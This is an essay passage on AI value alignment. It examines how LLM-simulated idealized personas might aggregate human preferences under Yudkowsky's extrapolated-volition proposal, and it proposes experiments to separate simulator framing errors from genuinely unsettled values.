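Yudkowsky's proposal doesn't go by majority vote, since a strong and unmuddled preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled preference of 60%. Preventing something also requires less agreement than bringing it about. When spread and muddle are too high, the AI leaves the question open and calls a programmer, or shuts down safely.

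A designer can roughly estimate spread by rerunning an idealized panel, and can detect some kinds of muddle by also asking the opposite question. Both checks are necessary. In Huang's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning nearly always answered "no" to both a question and its opposite, and did so again on a rerun, so rerunning alone would not have revealed the contradiction.

These quantities depend on the simulator as well as on the people being simulated. Jang and colleagues' personas were almost unanimous about climate adaptation, while real South Koreans were divided. An AI that counted the personas' agreement as coherence would act confidently on a consensus that doesn't exist. Using several simulators would catch some false consensus, but not the kind that models share because they learned from similar text.

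The order of reflection and agreement may matter too. In a forum thread titled *CEV*, commenters argue that agreement becomes harder to find the more one extrapolates, and that it might be better to combine people's wishes before extrapolating. In the cat panel, the six people could reflect alone and then meet, or they could agree on a position and then reflect on it. In the Korean debates, no speaker who had argued for an assigned side left it, so whichever step comes first could largely decide the result.

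### Giving up the search for a common answer

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, reject the aim itself. They describe a common picture of society in which people share a deep and perhaps hidden objective, so all disagreement comes from misunderstanding. On that picture, the task is to discover what "everyone's better self would endorse", and they cite Yudkowsky's paper as an example. They think that people don't share objectives and that no amount of argument will change this. Societies hold together anyway because they have ways to resolve conflicts, such as shared norms about appropriate behaviour. Trying to align everyone might do more harm than good if it meant one group imposing its values on others.

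This criticism is weaker against Yudkowsky than against a designer who expects the idealized panel to reach a verdict, because Yudkowsky allows that people's wishes may not cohere and says the attempt "must fail visibly and safely" if they don't. But his proposal still needs a large area of agreement to be of much use. If Leibo and colleagues are right, that area may be small, and the useful question about the cat is which arrangement the narrator and the ex-partner could both accept. A simulation can suggest arrangements, but it can't make either of them accept one, because neither took part.

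Another option is to keep real people in the process. Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah (2023), in *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems*, consider it problematic to leave reflection on values to AI agents, which may be unable to interpret values in context. They propose that people and AI reflect together, with the final decision left to the people. An idealized nurse would then be an adviser. The real nurse could read what several idealized versions of her concluded and decide which of them, if any, to listen to, though she might choose badly.

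### Two readings of a framing effect

Suppose the idealized nurse clears the narrator when she learns about the break-up first and blames the narrator when she learns about the cat first. This may be *simulator error*, where a truly reflective nurse would reach the same verdict either way and the model is reacting to the order of its text. It may also be an *unsettled question*, where the nurse's values don't determine an answer, so she really could end up on either side, and the simulation has correctly shown this.

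If the difference is an error, the designer should improve the simulator or average over the two orders. If the question is unsettled, averaging would produce a verdict that neither version of the nurse holds, and it would be more accurate to report that she has no verdict. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* draws a similar conclusion about Sobel's problem. If some of a person's informed selves recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives may be incomparable.

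A single change of verdict fits both readings, but other results can help to separate them.

| Test | Points to simulator error | Points to an unsettled question |
|---|---|---|
| Change something no reader would notice, such as where the instructions stand | the verdict changes | the verdict stays the same |
| Collect ratings on easy cases as well as hard ones | order moves the ratings about equally on both | order moves the ratings mainly on hard cases |
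| Replace the simulator | order moves different models in different directions | order moves the models in the same direction, for similar reasons |
| Give real people the same facts in two orders, with time to reflect | the two groups converge | the two groups stay apart |

Each test has a weakness. Ratings of very easy cases may already be at the end of the scale, so the easy cases should be clear but not extreme. Counting changed verdicts wouldn't work, because a purely mechanical shift in ratings also flips more close calls than clear ones. Models whose ratings shift in the same direction may have learned the same habit from similar training text.

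The test with real people is the most informative, but it can cover only days or weeks of reflection. Researchers also have to distinguish unsettled values from ordinary error, for example by showing participants both versions afterwards and asking whether they regard either answer as a mistake. In McKenzie and colleagues' beef experiment, few people changed their ratings even after reading arguments on both sides. If people who had reflected carefully on the cat still stood by different verdicts, that would be some evidence that the question has no settled answer. Asking the simulated nurse the same question would show much less, since simulated citizens in the Korean study usually switched sides when an opposing argument was labelled as their own.

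An order effect can come partly from the simulator and partly from unsettled values. If order moves real, reflective people by 8 points and their simulated counterparts by 30, the simulator accounts for the extra 22 points, and only the remaining 8 could reflect unsettled values. Even if order makes no difference to the simulated nurse, the question may still be unsettled, because the simulator may give every wise character the same opinion.

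None of the experiments described so far compares one idealizing instruction with another. A designer could do this by writing five versions of each panel member: the ordinary description, the same description with "you are fully informed" added, the same description with "you are the person you always wished to be" added, and two versions that supply the actual facts in opposite orders without claiming that the person is wise. With six people, two wordings of the question and 20 reruns of each combination, this would take only 1,200 ballots.

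Comparing the two orders of the facts measures how much the verdict depends on the order in which the nurse learns them. Comparing the ordinary description with the two flattering sentences measures the effect of the label without any new facts. If calling the nurse "fully informed" shifts her verdict as far as the facts do, or in the opposite direction, then her idealized verdict mostly reflects how the model writes wise characters.
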